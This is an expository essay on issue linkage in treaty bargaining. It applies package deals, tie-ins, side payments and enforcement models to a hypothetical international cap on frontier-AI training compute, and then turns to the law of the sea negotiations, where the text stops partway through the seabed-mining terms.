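# Issue linkage in treaty bargaining and the widening of international AI mandates

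## What issue linkage is and why a narrow AI agreement invites it

Issue linkage means negotiating two or more issues together so that states can trade a concession on one for a concession on another. It is common in diplomacy. In the climate talks, as Jepsen notes in *Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed*, governments bargain over finance, adaptation and technology transfer as well as emissions.

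Issue linkage comes up with advanced AI because researchers have proposed treaties with the single aim of preventing a catastrophe, while many of the governments that might have to sign care more about development finance, jobs, biased algorithms, and control over their citizens' data. A treaty's sponsors could add some of these issues to persuade those governments to join. People disagree about whether the sponsors need to do this and how the additions would affect the institution they want to build.

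### A cap on computing power, and whose consent it needs

Suppose a treaty caps the computing power that anyone may use to train frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. It also sets up an inspectorate to visit data centres and check training runs against the cap.

No such treaty exists, but most of its pieces appear in published proposals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate any model whose training takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would start at 10²¹ operations and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵, ten thousand times higher. Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could train models, and some a third, above which nobody could. The paper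 itself recommends something softer than a flat cap. Above its threshold, a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause a project whose risks were unacceptable. Computing power is practical to regulate because advanced chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can find, count and withhold them.

The narrow treaty imagined here is limited to preventing catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems. Scholefield and colleagues similarly leave out risks to the labour market, the environment and global equality, because the proposals they reviewed do not directly apply to those risks. The separation is imperfect, since they count bias among the malfunctions of general-purpose AI.

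States with frontier developers, chiefly the United States and China, would give up the most. Their companies could no longer pull ahead by buying more chips, and foreign inspectors would enter some of these countries' most closely guarded buildings. In return, each would get a check on the other that neither can obtain alone. The cap would restrain very little without these states.

The next group is the states in the chip supply chain. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, Taiwan fabricates most leading-edge chips, and South Korea supplies much of the memory. A cap might reduce their firms' sales, and verification would probably require them to record where chips go. Their place in the supply chain also gives them leverage. Scholefield and colleagues report that checking compliance will likely take international cooperation because the hardware supply chain is global.

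States that host data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, want investment, and inspections may deter some investors. These states could also profit from staying outside the treaty if developers moved large training runs to their territory. This movement of restricted activity to states outside an agreement is called leakage.

The remaining states, which make up most of the world's governments, have no frontier developer and few advanced chips, so the cap forbids them almost nothing they could do today. It may hurt them later by closing off the option of building their own frontier system or by delaying useful systems built elsewhere. They benefit from the protection against catastrophe whether or not they sign. Their signatures still have some value because they add legitimacy, bring votes if the talks take place in the United Nations, and leave fewer countries where restricted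 activity could move. Many of these states would ask for capacity building, meaning help with skills, infrastructure, computing power and institutions.

This unevenness invites linkage. Conconi (2018), in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, starts from what economists call Coasian bargaining, the idea that parties can reach a deal that benefits all of them as long as nothing restricts what they may trade. A government that gains little from the cap might accept it together with a development fund. Adding an issue can open what negotiators call a zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every needed party prefers to no deal, but it can also close one. Conconi explains that governments don't negotiate everything at once, as the idea would imply if taken to its limit, because bargaining becomes slower and more expensive as the number of issues and parties grows. She adds that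 cash could in principle replace many linkages, but governments rarely use it.

### Packages, tie-ins and payments

A package deal is a set of linked issues that states must accept or reject as a whole. The standard example is the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiation that created the World Trade Organization. Its participants decided at the outset that governments would have to accept most of the results together, including agreements on tariffs, investment measures and intellectual property. The round also produced a new agreement on trade in services, and Leebron (2002), in *Linkages*, thinks many governments would have stayed out of it without the link to the rest.

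A tie-in is a rule that bars a state from joining the agreement on one issue without joining on the others. If the compute treaty had a companion agreement on data governance, a tie-in would stop a government from signing the compute treaty alone. Packages and tie-ins often go together, as they did in the Uruguay Round, but a package is the combined deal on offer, while a tie-in rules out the smaller agreements that some states might prefer. Conconi and Perroni modelled tie-ins between trade and environmental talks and found that such a rule can make a joint agreement more viable or make a viable one unstable.

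A side payment is money, technology or another benefit given in return for a state's consent, without adding a subject to the treaty. The United States might, for example, help to finance a power station in a country that agrees to admit inspectors. Many scholars use the term more loosely. *Conceptualising Interconnections in Global Governance* (Betts 2006) describes a literature that counts linked issues themselves as side payments. The narrower sense is more useful for judging institutions because it distinguishes financing a power station, which leaves the treaty's text unchanged, from adding a chapter on energy.

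A mandate consists of the purposes and functions that a founding text gives an international body. The inspectorate's mandate might be only to verify that no one trains a model above the cap. Mission drift is a shift of an institution's work, money or powers away from its original core purpose. Even with this narrow mandate, the inspectorate would have drifted if, ten years later, it spent most of its budget on training courses and left half its planned inspections undone. A broad mandate is different from mission drift, because a body can carry out two assigned jobs well for decades.

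### Linkage for leverage and linkage by connection

In *Why Collaborate?* (1980), the political scientist Ernst Haas drew a widely used distinction between tactical linkage, in which negotiators join unrelated issues for leverage, and substantive linkage, in which they join issues because one affects the other. He pointed to earlier work by Kenneth Oye for both terms.

The Nixon administration provides a clear case of tactical linkage. Between 1969 and 1972 it wanted Japan to limit its textile exports, and it succeeded by tying the question to an unrelated issue, the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since the Second World War. A strong government can also decline to link issues. Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, points out that Nixon and Henry Kissinger refused to use the same method on Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, although the threat to American industry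 and the available leverage were similar.

Promising farm subsidies in exchange for a signature on the compute treaty would be a tactical link. Adding a rule on reporting chip sales would be a substantive one, because inspectors cannot easily count training runs if they do not know where the chips are. Many likely demands fall between these two. For example, a government might argue that the cap will delay cheap AI services for poor countries, and that the treaty should therefore include compensation for them. That government would call the link substantive, but a negotiator who doubts the delay would call it tactical.

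Haas would have taken that quarrel seriously. As Betts explains his view, issues belong together when policymakers come to share an understanding of cause and effect, and no fact about the world settles the grouping by itself. Haas's own verdict on the law of the sea shows how contestable such groupings are. He called that negotiation "premature" packaging and thought its very mixed subjects had nothing in common except their location in the sea. A blog post that quotes the passage, *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), calls it flatly wrong. Only the bargain holds a tactical link in place, so the link is vulnerable once one side has what it wanted, whereas a substantive link has a reason behind it that can outlast the bargain.

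States can also link issues to keep their own side together. Haas cites Robert Rothstein's study of the 1970s commodity talks, in which the Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries, wanted a single programme covering many raw materials. Rothstein thought the coalition linked the issues essentially as a tactic, only to hold its very mixed membership together. The "everyone else" of the compute treaty would be at least as mixed, and if those states bargained as a bloc, their demands could grow for reasons that have little to do with AI.

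Oye later also distinguished exchange from extortion, a distinction Leebron discusses. Extortion here means insisting on a link when one would gain from cooperating on the original issue anyway. By that definition, many demands for benefits in return for signing the cap would be extortion, because the states making them also gain from avoiding a catastrophe. The word is probably too harsh, since negotiators routinely seek a larger share of a joint benefit. Leebron observes that the distinction blurs once the parties also have to divide the gains from a deal.

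### Negotiation, enforcement and participation

Haas's distinction concerns why issues go together. The economist Giovanni Maggi, in a 2016 survey that Conconi summarises, sorted linkages by what they do.

Negotiation linkage means bargaining over policies in different areas within a single negotiation. In one model that Conconi describes, a large country lowers its tariffs for a small one, which adopts labour or environmental standards in return. Negotiating a compute cap and a development fund together would fit this description.

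Enforcement linkage means punishing a violation in one area with sanctions in another. For example, the European Union can withdraw its tariff preferences from a developing country that violates the international conventions on forced labour. Under the compute treaty, a state that hid a training run might face higher tariffs on its exports.

Participation linkage uses the incentives to join one agreement to bring states into another. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage* begins its explanation with free-riding. No country can be excluded from the benefits of a stable climate, so each is tempted to leave the work of protecting it to others. Economists call benefits that can be withheld from outsiders club goods. One proposal in that literature tied environmental cooperation to joint research and development, so that a country that did nothing about pollution would also lose the shared technology.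 Safety from an AI catastrophe is like a stable climate in that no country can be excluded from it, and access to subsidised computing power or the best models could serve as the club good.

The same concession can fit more than one of Maggi's headings. For example, negotiators might agree on subsidised computing power in the same talks as the cap, reserve it for members, and withdraw it from any member that cheats. They would still have to decide who runs the scheme.

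### Where a concession can land

For example, a government with no frontier AI developer might say it will sign the treaty if its universities get affordable computing power.

The sponsors could meet the demand through a side deal. A rich state could sign a contract with the government, or a development bank could lend it the money. Neither would require changing the treaty's text or telling the inspectorate.

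They could write an obligation into the treaty, in an article requiring wealthy parties to provide a certain amount of computing power each year. The treaty would then cover a second subject, but the duty would fall on states, and the inspectorate would have no new task unless another article created one. Trade agreements contain many such clauses. Conconi reports a comparison of 14 EU and 14 American trade agreements in which the EU agreements had almost four times as many provisions on subjects beyond the World Trade Organization's mandate. Many of the EU's obligations were not legally enforceable.

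Or they could make the concession a function of the new body. The founding text would require the inspectorate to run a computing programme for developing countries and would provide the staff and budget. Only this option widens the mandate directly. An obligation can widen it indirectly, because parties who have been promised something usually want somebody to check that it is delivered, and the existing secretariat is the convenient choice.

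A promise of subsidised computing power that the inspectorate must administer is harder to classify. It looks like a side payment because it is given in return for consent, but it is also a treaty obligation because the parties have bound themselves to fund it. Whatever the negotiators call the concession, it adds a function to the mandate because the inspectorate's staff have to run the subsidy.

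A defender of the arrangement could reasonably reply that an inspectorate that supplies the chips can see how recipients use them, so the programme might count as a tool of verification. How far that reply works depends on the division of labour. If a development bank chooses the recipients and pays, and the inspectorate only certifies that each of them respects the cap, the mandate barely grows, because certification is a form of inspection. If the inspectorate also decides who gets how much, it needs criteria of need, a way to hear complaints and people who understand universities. Leebron notes that linkage can bring in questions that neither issue raised separately, and how to share out chips fairly is one of them. The same officials might also have to accuse a government of cheating while handling its application for support.

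The International Atomic Energy Agency has combined such jobs since its founding in 1957. It inspects nuclear material and helps its members use nuclear technology. Its mandate is broad by design, so the assistance would count as mission drift only if it began to displace the agency's core work.

### Widening by bargain and widening by interpretation

In each of these cases, governments agree to the wider mandate in negotiations and ratify it. A mandate can also grow afterwards, without any exchange of concessions, when members, officials or judges read an old text more broadly. The Charter of the United Nations does not mention peacekeeping. The General Assembly and Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld created the first armed peacekeeping force in 1956, during the Suez crisis, and peacekeeping has since become one of the organisation's best-known activities.

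The compute treaty would be open to issue linkage because its cap would need regular revision. Better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given model needs, so a cap that is adequate one year may be too loose the next. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet at least once a year to review the number, and other researchers think a review every couple of months is more realistic. Any member could use these meetings to raise other issues. If the founding text refers to "risks from advanced AI", a majority might one day decide that unemployment is such a risk.

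This kind of growth is far from automatic. In *Transformations in World Politics*, Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues (2005) review Haas's decades of research on international organisations. European integration began with coal and steel and spread, but most of the cooperation he studied remained "encapsulated", with few signs of expanding.

The two routes can be hard to separate in practice. Negotiators who cannot agree whether to include labour may settle on a vague phrase that each side reads its own way. The phrase is a concession made during bargaining, but it affects the mandate years later, through interpretation. So if a body drifts into a task that nobody bargained for, that is weak evidence against bundling as the cause.

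### Two claims about bundling

Arguments about how wide an AI treaty should be tend to rest on one of two claims. The first is that bundling is necessary because the states whose consent the cap needs will not join, or will not stay, unless the treaty also covers what they want. This claim depends heavily on which states those are, since a cap that needs five governments faces a different problem from one that needs a hundred and fifty. It also depends on the agreement's depth, meaning how far it makes states change what they would otherwise do. Depth can fall as membership rises, and a treaty that every state joined would achieve little without working inspections.

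The other claim is that bundling guarantees mission drift. On this view, once the agreement covers development, bias or labour, the inspectorate will shift attention and money to those issues, and its work to prevent catastrophe will suffer.

Both are strong claims, because "necessary" and "guarantees" allow no exceptions. A narrow treaty that won every state it needed, even with the help of side payments, would refute the claim about participation. A bundled institution that kept to its core task for a long time would refute the claim about drift. Neither case would refute the weaker claims that bundling often helps to recruit members and often raises the risk of drift. If both strong claims are true, the sponsors of a compute cap have to choose between an inspectorate that too few states accept and one that will lose its purpose.

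## How adding an issue can create or destroy a deal

Two governments with different priorities can both gain if each gives way on the issue that matters less to it. *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett, 1979) used the economics of exchange to explain linkage this way. Most of the linkages then in the news seemed to Tollison and Willett to be attempts by governments with a veto or a dominant position on one issue to use it as leverage on others, but mutual gain gave governments another motive for linking issues.

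Suppose that under a fishing agreement country A would gain 5 and country B would lose 2, and that under an aviation agreement B would gain 5 and A would lose 2. B would reject the fishing agreement by itself and A would reject the aviation agreement, so separate talks would produce nothing. If they sign both, each gains 3 overall. The two issues don't need to be related, but the losses have to fall on different countries. If A lost from both agreements, combining them would only give A more reason to refuse.

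*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) treats the issues and the parties as things that negotiators choose. Adding an issue can create joint gains that open or widen the zone of possible agreement. It can also give a powerful party a one-sided gain, or shrink the zone until no deal is possible. Removing an issue can have the same effects, so negotiators can sometimes save a failing deal by dropping one. Sebenius, who was also writing a book on the law of the sea talks and their dispute over seabed mining, drew his examples from a range of negotiations.

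Adding a party can also open a zone of agreement. In one of Sebenius's examples, the owner of a business of uncertain value is negotiating with a buyer who dislikes risk more than the owner does. Suppose the business is worth 100 on average, the owner would sell for 95, and the buyer would pay only 85, so no price suits both. If the buyer brings in equal partners, each carries only part of the risk. In Sebenius's formula, *n* such buyers will together pay up to μ − (γ/2*n*)σ², where μ is the average value, σ² measures how uncertain it is, and γ is each buyer's dislike of risk. Four buyers would discount the price by 3.75 instead of 15 and could offer 96.25. Similarly, a group of middle-sized states might jointly fund an inspectorate of uncertain cost that none would fund alone.

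### A worked example

The compute treaty involves three groups. Each acts as a single party, and the cap needs the consent of all three. Host states have large data centres but no frontier developer. All the figures below are invented, and zero is the value of having no treaty.

| | Frontier states | Host states | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap alone | +6 | −1 | −2 |
| Capacity fund | −4 | +2 | +3 |
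| **Cap and fund** | **+2** | **+1** | **+1** |
| Further clause | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| **Cap, fund and clause** | **−1** | **+2** | **+2** |

The frontier states gain 6 from the cap alone, but it fails because host states and other states lose 3 and would do better with no treaty. A capacity fund, which pays for computing power and training in those countries, would bring them in. The fund costs the frontier states 4 and is worth 5 to the recipients, so every group gains from the cap and the fund together. The fund may be worth more than it costs because a company with idle chips can lend them for less than a university would pay to buy its own.

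Now the recipients ask for one more clause, which would oblige frontier developers to license their models cheaply to members. This would leave the frontier states at −1, so they refuse the deal. All three groups fall back to zero, including the recipients, who would have gained 1 without the clause.

This clause reduces the treaty's total value, because the frontier states lose 3 and the others gain only 2 in total. If host states and other states gained 2 each, the clause would add to the total value but still leave the frontier states at −1.

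A smaller fund would save the treaty. If its costs and benefits shrink in proportion, the clause plus half the fund leaves the frontier states at +1, host states at +1 and other states at +0.5. So adding the clause destroys the deal only if governments refuse to shrink the fund. They could easily refuse, since governments that won a fund in an earlier round of talks would probably regard it as settled.

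These sums also assume that the frontier states need every other state to agree. They might instead agree on a cap among themselves, but some training would then move to states outside the deal. If this leakage leaves the smaller deal worth +1 to them, they prefer the package, which is worth +2, but they prefer the smaller deal if it is worth +3. The more training would move, the more the other states can demand in return for their consent.

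Even at +3, states might still agree to a smaller package. With seven-tenths of the fund and no extra clause, the frontier states get +3.2, host states +0.4 and other states +0.1. But host states may turn this down. If the frontier states are going ahead anyway, a host state can stay outside, attract the displaced training runs and still get some of the protection. It would then compare the package with that outcome instead of with zero.

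The order of the talks can also matter. Conconi describes a model by the economist Brian Copeland in which countries negotiate over trade and global pollution. Exporters of pollution-intensive goods want to settle free trade first because that strengthens their position in the later talks on pollution, while importers want to negotiate the two together. States that want a capacity fund would have a similar reason to insist on negotiating it alongside the cap, since the frontier states would have less reason to pay once the cap was in force.

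### Paying in cash

The frontier states could also skip the fund and pay for signatures directly. In the example, the host states would sign for slightly more than 1 and the other states for slightly more than 2. The frontier states would keep almost 3, compared with 2 under the full package.

Cash is no longer the better choice for the frontier states if the recipients hold out for more. To leave both groups at +1, as the package does, the frontier states would have to pay 5 and keep only 1. The fund does better here because the example assumes computing power is worth more to the recipients than to the states that give it. If it were worth the same to both, the fund would have no advantage over cash.

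Conconi (2001), in *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions*, considers money more efficient than linkage where governments can use it, and linkage helpful where they cannot. Negotiators can set a payment at the exact amount needed, and they don't need a second issue on which the gains are reversed. Domestic politics probably helps explain why governments rarely pay this way. A legislature that would fund computing centres equipped by its own companies might balk at a transfer to a foreign treasury.

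Offering a concession on another issue instead of money can also harm countries outside the deal. In a 2007 model by Nuno Limão that Conconi reviews, a large country that lowers its tariffs for a small one in exchange for labour standards gains a reason to raise its tariffs on everyone else, because higher tariffs on others make its concession more valuable. Frontier states that offered access to computing power in exchange for signatures would have a similar incentive to make access harder for non-members.

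### When a tie-in helps and when it backfires

A tie-in goes further than linkage by ruling out separate agreements. Its supporters expect it to stop free-riding, since a country could no longer join the agreement it likes while staying out of the one it finds burdensome. Conconi and Perroni (2001), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, worked out when a tie-in stops free-riding and when it backfires.

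Conconi and Perroni model three identical countries that trade with one another and suffer equally from global pollution. Each sets tariffs on imports and a tax on emissions. The countries first form agreements, and may choose different partners for each issue. They then set their policies, cooperating with their partners and competing with everyone else. Conconi and Perroni ask whether an agreement among all three countries on both issues would hold. A country's threat to leave counts only if the others cannot respond in a way that makes leaving pointless.

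The table gives the payoffs for two of the cases they computed. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the country that leaves and the second is for each of the other two.

| What the countries do | Trade matters a lot | Trade matters little |
|---|---|---|
| All three cooperate on both issues | 0.722 each | 0.907 each |
| One leaves the environmental agreement only | 0.742 / 0.697 | 0.936 / 0.867 |
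| One leaves both agreements | 0.642 / 0.695 | 0.923 / 0.866 |
| One leaves both, and the others keep only trade | 0.607 / 0.692 | 0.859 / 0.868 |
| All three cooperate on trade only | 0.696 each | 0.870 each |
| Nobody cooperates | 0.656 each | 0.863 each |

When trade matters a lot, tying the environmental agreement to the trade agreement keeps countries in both. Without the tie-in, one country can leave the environmental agreement, stay in the trade agreement, and raise its payoff from 0.722 to 0.742. The other two could retaliate by ending their own environmental cooperation, but their payoffs would drop from 0.697 to 0.696, so they put up with the free-rider. With the tie-in, a country that leaves one agreement has to leave both and would get only 0.642, so it stays.

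Where trade matters little, the tie-in breaks an agreement that would otherwise have held. A country that leaves both agreements gets 0.923 if the other two keep cooperating on both issues, compared with 0.907 if it stays. Without a tie-in, the other two would respond by dropping environmental cooperation and keeping their trade bloc, which raises their own payoff from 0.866 to 0.868 and cuts the leaver's to 0.859. Knowing this, no country leaves. With the tie-in, the pair must cooperate on both issues or on neither. Ending all cooperation would lower their payoff to 0.863, so they keep cooperating on both, and a country gains by leaving.

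The result depends on how much a country would lose without trade cooperation if it left, and on whether the other two would keep their environmental agreement without it. In the second case they wouldn't, because pollution damage rises steeply with emissions. When two countries cut their emissions, the third country's own emissions harm it less, so it pollutes more. Conconi and Perroni also computed cases in which linking the issues made no difference. They conclude that linkage suits environmental problems that are small compared with the stakes in trade, and is more likely to obstruct agreement on something as large as climate change.

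They also tried 190 combinations of two of the model's parameters. The tie-in mattered in 37% of them, stabilising the agreement in nine out of ten of those cases and breaking it in the rest. Because the combinations are assumptions, these shares are weak evidence of the odds in a real negotiation. The results also depend on the bargaining rule. If countries can pay one another within an agreement, the tie-in no longer matters in the first case in the table but still breaks the agreement in the second.

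The compute treaty might link its cap on training to a programme of subsidised computing power. Suppose a host state considers leaving the cap. The link gives it a reason to stay if it would badly miss the computing power and the remaining members would keep capping their own training anyway. But if the computing power is worth little to it and leakage makes the remaining members want to suspend the cap, the link protects the state that leaves, because the others cannot suspend the cap without also closing the computing programme.

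### Punishing a breach of one agreement through another

Conconi and Perroni assume that countries keep the agreements they sign. Much of the other research is about why they would. No world authority can force a government to comply, so in these models an agreement lasts only while a government would lose more from retaliation than it would gain by cheating. Enforcement linkage increases the retaliation a cheating government would face.

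A bigger penalty does not always deter cheating better. In 1990 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston studied firms that collude in several markets, and Conconi restates their result for governments. If the governments are alike, and the two issues are alike and do not affect each other, linking enforcement adds nothing, because a government that will lose both agreements for breaking one might as well break both. Suppose that a government that cheats on either agreement gains 5 now and loses 4 later. If it cheats on both, it gains 10 and loses 8, so it still comes out ahead.

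Linkage can help when the issues differ. Suppose a government gains 2 and loses 5 by cheating on a trade agreement, but gains 5 and loses 4 by cheating on the compute cap. If governments enforce the two separately, the trade agreement holds and the cap fails. If they link them, so that cheating on either brings both penalties, a government that cheats gains at most 7 and loses 9. Both agreements then hold, because the trade penalty exceeds the gain from cheating on trade by 3, which more than covers the cap's shortfall of 1.

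Often there is no spare enforcement power to shift between issues, because governments have already pushed each agreement as far as the threat of retaliation allows. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, modelled two countries that cooperate on tariffs and on taxes against pollution. When the two policies do not interact and one is easier to enforce, linking them strengthens cooperation on one at the expense of the other. For example, governments might get stricter environmental standards but also higher tariffs.

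Both agreements can improve if the policies are strategic complements, meaning that raising one makes it more worthwhile to raise the other. A cheating government wants to raise its tariff and cut its pollution tax. If the policies are complements, each move makes the other less attractive, so the government gains less from cheating on both agreements at once than the sum of what it would gain from cheating on each alone. In Limão's model, the policies are complements only if pollution crosses borders, governments care a lot about it, and import-competing industries have little political power. He infers that linkage is unlikely to create extra enforcement for poor countries that give pollution little weight.

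The economist Giancarlo Spagnolo found in *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* that linking issues can strengthen or weaken enforcement. If the issues are substitutes, a government that loses one benefit values the other more. Linkage then strengthens enforcement, because losing both benefits at once hurts more than the sum of the separate losses. If the issues are complements, linkage weakens enforcement, and Spagnolo suggests that governments may do better to delegate them to separate national agencies.

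Limão and Spagnolo mean different things by "complements", which is why they seem to contradict each other. Limão explains that in Spagnolo's model each policy produces a separate payoff, and the policies interact through how the government values those payoffs together. In Limão's model the policies affect each other directly, as a tariff on cars and an environmental tax on oil do.

A capacity fund would be a poor way to enforce the compute cap, whichever model is right. The threat to withdraw it would deter the states that receive it, most of which could not train a frontier system. The frontier states pay for the fund, so cancelling it in response to a breach by one of them would save them 4 in the worked example. Deterring them would take a threat to withdraw something they value, such as access to one another's markets or chips.

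Governments can also prohibit this kind of sanction. Conconi calls this rule "separation" and finds that it can hinder or help cooperation. It removes a punishment, but it can make partial deals harder to sustain and so push countries towards a broad one.

### Why governments do not link everything

Most of these models leave out the effort of negotiating. Sebenius warned that unintended complexity, unforeseen connections between issues and the need for more information could all upset his analysis. Perez, in *Multiple Regimes, Issue Linkage, and International Cooperation*, points out that Spagnolo's model assumes complete information and ignores the effort of widening an agreement. That effort grows quickly because negotiators can trade off any two issues against each other. Two issues make one pair, five make ten, and ten make 45.

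Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal name two further drawbacks in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*. One is hold-up, in which a party whose consent is necessary delays the agreement to extract more. In the worked example, the package leaves the frontier states a gain of 2. They could give another 1.5 to either the host states or the other states and still gain, but if both groups insist on it, the package collapses. The other drawback is unravelling, in which failure on one issue spreads to the rest. If a frontier state's legislature stopped paying into the fund, the recipients would still be under a cap that does them more harm than good, and they would have reason to leave it.

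Despite these drawbacks, Koremenos and her co-authors expect agreements to cover more issues as the number and variety of parties grow. States in similar positions tend to want similar things, so they have little to trade. Each newcomer is likely to differ from the existing members, as when developing countries join a group of rich ones, and these differences make exchanges possible. For example, rich states that need poorer ones for an environmental agreement often add development and technology to it. Variety can also cause conflict, so Koremenos and her co-authors do not claim that it makes cooperation easier in general. They expect governments to keep adding issues until the drawbacks of another one would equal its benefits.

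On this reasoning, a cap negotiated by five similar governments would stay fairly narrow, while one that needed 150 governments would come to include a fund and several other subjects. This is a prediction about what sensible governments will choose, and it does not show that a large, narrow treaty is impossible.

The evidence offered with the conjecture that scope grows with the number of parties is thin. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, drew together eight studies of international institutions, and none tested it. They also expected scope to grow when states disagree more about how to share the gains, or have stronger incentives to cheat. A study of environmental agreements supported both ideas, while a study of aviation gave qualified evidence against the one about sharing gains. There is also statistical work on linkage, but some of the best known concerns military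 alliances of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

In their environmental study, Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach found that when some countries pollute and others suffer, the polluters won't join an institution that relies mainly on sanctions, because they know they will be its targets. The victims can pay them to stop instead. A host state that profits from leakage is in much the same position as an upstream polluter.

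### Where the models fit AI badly

In the worked example, the cap is worth +6 to the frontier states, but no government could know that figure. Suppose the cap is worth +14 to them if dangerous systems are close and −2 if they are not. A government that thinks the two cases are equally likely would value the cap at +6 and the package at +2, and would sign. A government that thinks there is a one in four chance that dangerous systems are close would value the cap at +2 and the package at −2, and would refuse. The two governments could therefore disagree about whether a zone of possible agreement exists even if they agreed on the value of everything else in the package.

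Governments are also unsure what others want. Koremenos and colleagues point out that states may have reasons to misrepresent their preferences. A host state that would lose 1 from the cap might claim it would lose 3 and ask for a larger fund, and the frontier states would find this hard to check.

The stakes are also likely to change. If new evidence made dangerous systems look more remote, the cap's value to the frontier states might fall from +6 to +3, and a fund that still cost 4 would leave them with a net loss. A flexible treaty could let the fund shrink or grow with the cap's value. Five of the eight studies that Koremenos and colleagues compared supported their expectation that states build in more flexibility when they are less sure how the world works. The drawback of flexibility here is that every review of the fund would give its recipients and payers a chance to make new demands.

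The enforcement models have a harder problem because they mostly depend on governments meeting again under similar conditions, so that the prospect of retaliation keeps them honest. Koremenos and her co-authors make a similar assumption about the future and explicitly exclude crises in which immediate incentives overwhelm it. They note that if a first strike could paralyse an opponent, enforcement would overshadow every other question in an arms control agreement. A state that expected a secret training run to give it a lasting military lead would be in a similar position. Threatening it with sanctions on more issues might do little to deter it, because it would expect to be strong enough to ignore them by the time they arrived.

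The three countries in Conconi and Perroni's model are identical, but the effect of a country leaving a compute treaty would depend heavily on which one left. If Malaysia left, the others could probably keep the cap and try to limit leakage through controls on chip exports. If the United States or China left, the other would have little reason to keep restraining its own developers, with or without a tie-in.

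## The law of the sea package deal and its partial undoing

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982, covered almost every use of the ocean in one treaty. About 170 parties have joined it, but the United States, which originally wanted to negotiate only a few of its subjects, has not. People can cite this case to argue either that bundling is necessary or that it is a mistake.

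### How a narrow agenda became a wide one

Coastal countries had traditionally controlled a strip of water about three nautical miles wide, called the territorial sea. By the late 1960s many of them were claiming twelve miles. A twelve-mile limit would have put more than 100 straits inside some country's territory, including the Strait of Gibraltar, which is eight miles wide. Foreign submarines would have had to surface to pass through these straits, and foreign aircraft would have needed permission to fly over them. The United States and the Soviet Union found this unacceptable, and early in 1967 they proposed a conference specifically on straits, overflight, the width of the territorial sea and fisheries (United Nations 1998).

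By December 1968 the two governments had a draft of three articles, which the State Department's *Oceans Policy* summarises. The third gave coastal states preferential fishing rights, so even this short draft included something for countries without large navies. In March 1969 the department's fisheries office warned that consulting NATO allies would make the fishing terms unacceptable to developing countries and wide agreement impossible.

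A conference in 1958 produced four separate conventions but could not settle the width of the territorial sea. Governments tried a narrower negotiation at a second conference in 1960, which took up only that question and fishing limits. Its main compromise fell one vote short of the necessary two-thirds.

The agenda began to widen in November 1967, when Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, asked the General Assembly to create an international regime for the deep seabed. Pardo wanted countries to treat the potato-sized, metal-rich nodules on the ocean floor as the "common heritage of mankind" and mine them mainly for the benefit of poorer states. Kikugawa (1999), in *A theoretical analysis of the Law of the Sea negotiation*, traces the excitement about the nodules to a 1965 book by John Mero, who estimated that the Pacific alone held 1.66 trillion tons of them and expected few technical problems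 in mining them. The Group of 77 generally welcomed Pardo's idea.

The boundary of the international seabed depended on where national waters ended. In 1969 several developing countries used that connection to turn a question about the seabed boundary into a review of the whole law of the sea. According to United Nations records, their amendments described the problems of the high seas, territorial waters, the continental shelf and the deep seabed as "closely linked together". A year later the General Assembly asked the committee that had been studying the seabed to prepare a conference covering the whole subject.

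The United States first objected to such a broad conference and then co-sponsored the resolution that called it. Kikugawa explains that American officials expected a package to win them freedom of navigation quickly, in return for concessions on seabed mining. But the conference did not finish until 1982.

The package contained both kinds of link that Haas distinguished. The boundary of the seabed and the width of national waters were connected in substance, but only the bargain linked a submarine's right to stay submerged in the Strait of Gibraltar to the question of who should profit from nickel in the Pacific.

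### Consensus and the central trade

Developing countries could outvote the naval powers, but the naval powers were unlikely to obey rules they had voted against. The conference therefore adopted what delegates called the Gentleman's Agreement, which they kept to for eight years. Under it, they were to make every effort to reach consensus and, in the words of the Final Act (United Nations, 1982), to hold no vote on substance "until all efforts at consensus have been exhausted".

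The conference also agreed in 1974 to work towards a package deal, and the final treaty allowed no reservations, so a state could not sign while exempting itself from an article it disliked. When some delegations tried to loosen this rule in 1982, one delegate warned that reservations would "completely shatter" the draft, according to a United Nations record of the meeting. The rule protected states that had made concessions. A country that had accepted foreign warships in its straits did not want the naval powers to opt out of the seabed chapter later.

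Under the consensus rule and the package deal, no chapter was final until all of them were agreed. Negotiators had essentially finished the navigation articles by 1977, but the naval powers could not secure those terms until the dispute over seabed mining was settled. This gave the Group of 77 leverage, but the talks went on for another five years, during which the United States elected a government that disliked the bargain.

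When the conference opened, 25 states still claimed a territorial sea of three miles and 66 claimed twelve. The naval powers accepted twelve, and in return the coastal states accepted "transit passage", a new right for ships, aircraft and submerged submarines to cross straits without delay. Coastal states also got an exclusive economic zone, in which they control the fish, oil and minerals up to 200 miles from shore. These zones contain about 87% of the known and estimated oil and gas under the sea. Under the same deal, developing countries as a group were to get a seabed-mining regime on terms that favoured them.

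### The mining terms

Part XI of the treaty created an International Seabed Authority to license mining beyond national waters. A company that wanted a licence had to survey two sites of equal estimated value at its own expense. The Authority would give it one and reserve the other for competitors, either developing countries or the Enterprise, a mining business that the Authority would run.

The treaty capped total production from the seabed during a 25-year interim period, using a formula tied to growth in world demand for nickel. The cap protected countries that mined the same metals on land. These included poor copper and cobalt producers such as Zaire and Zambia, but also Canada, then a leading nickel producer.

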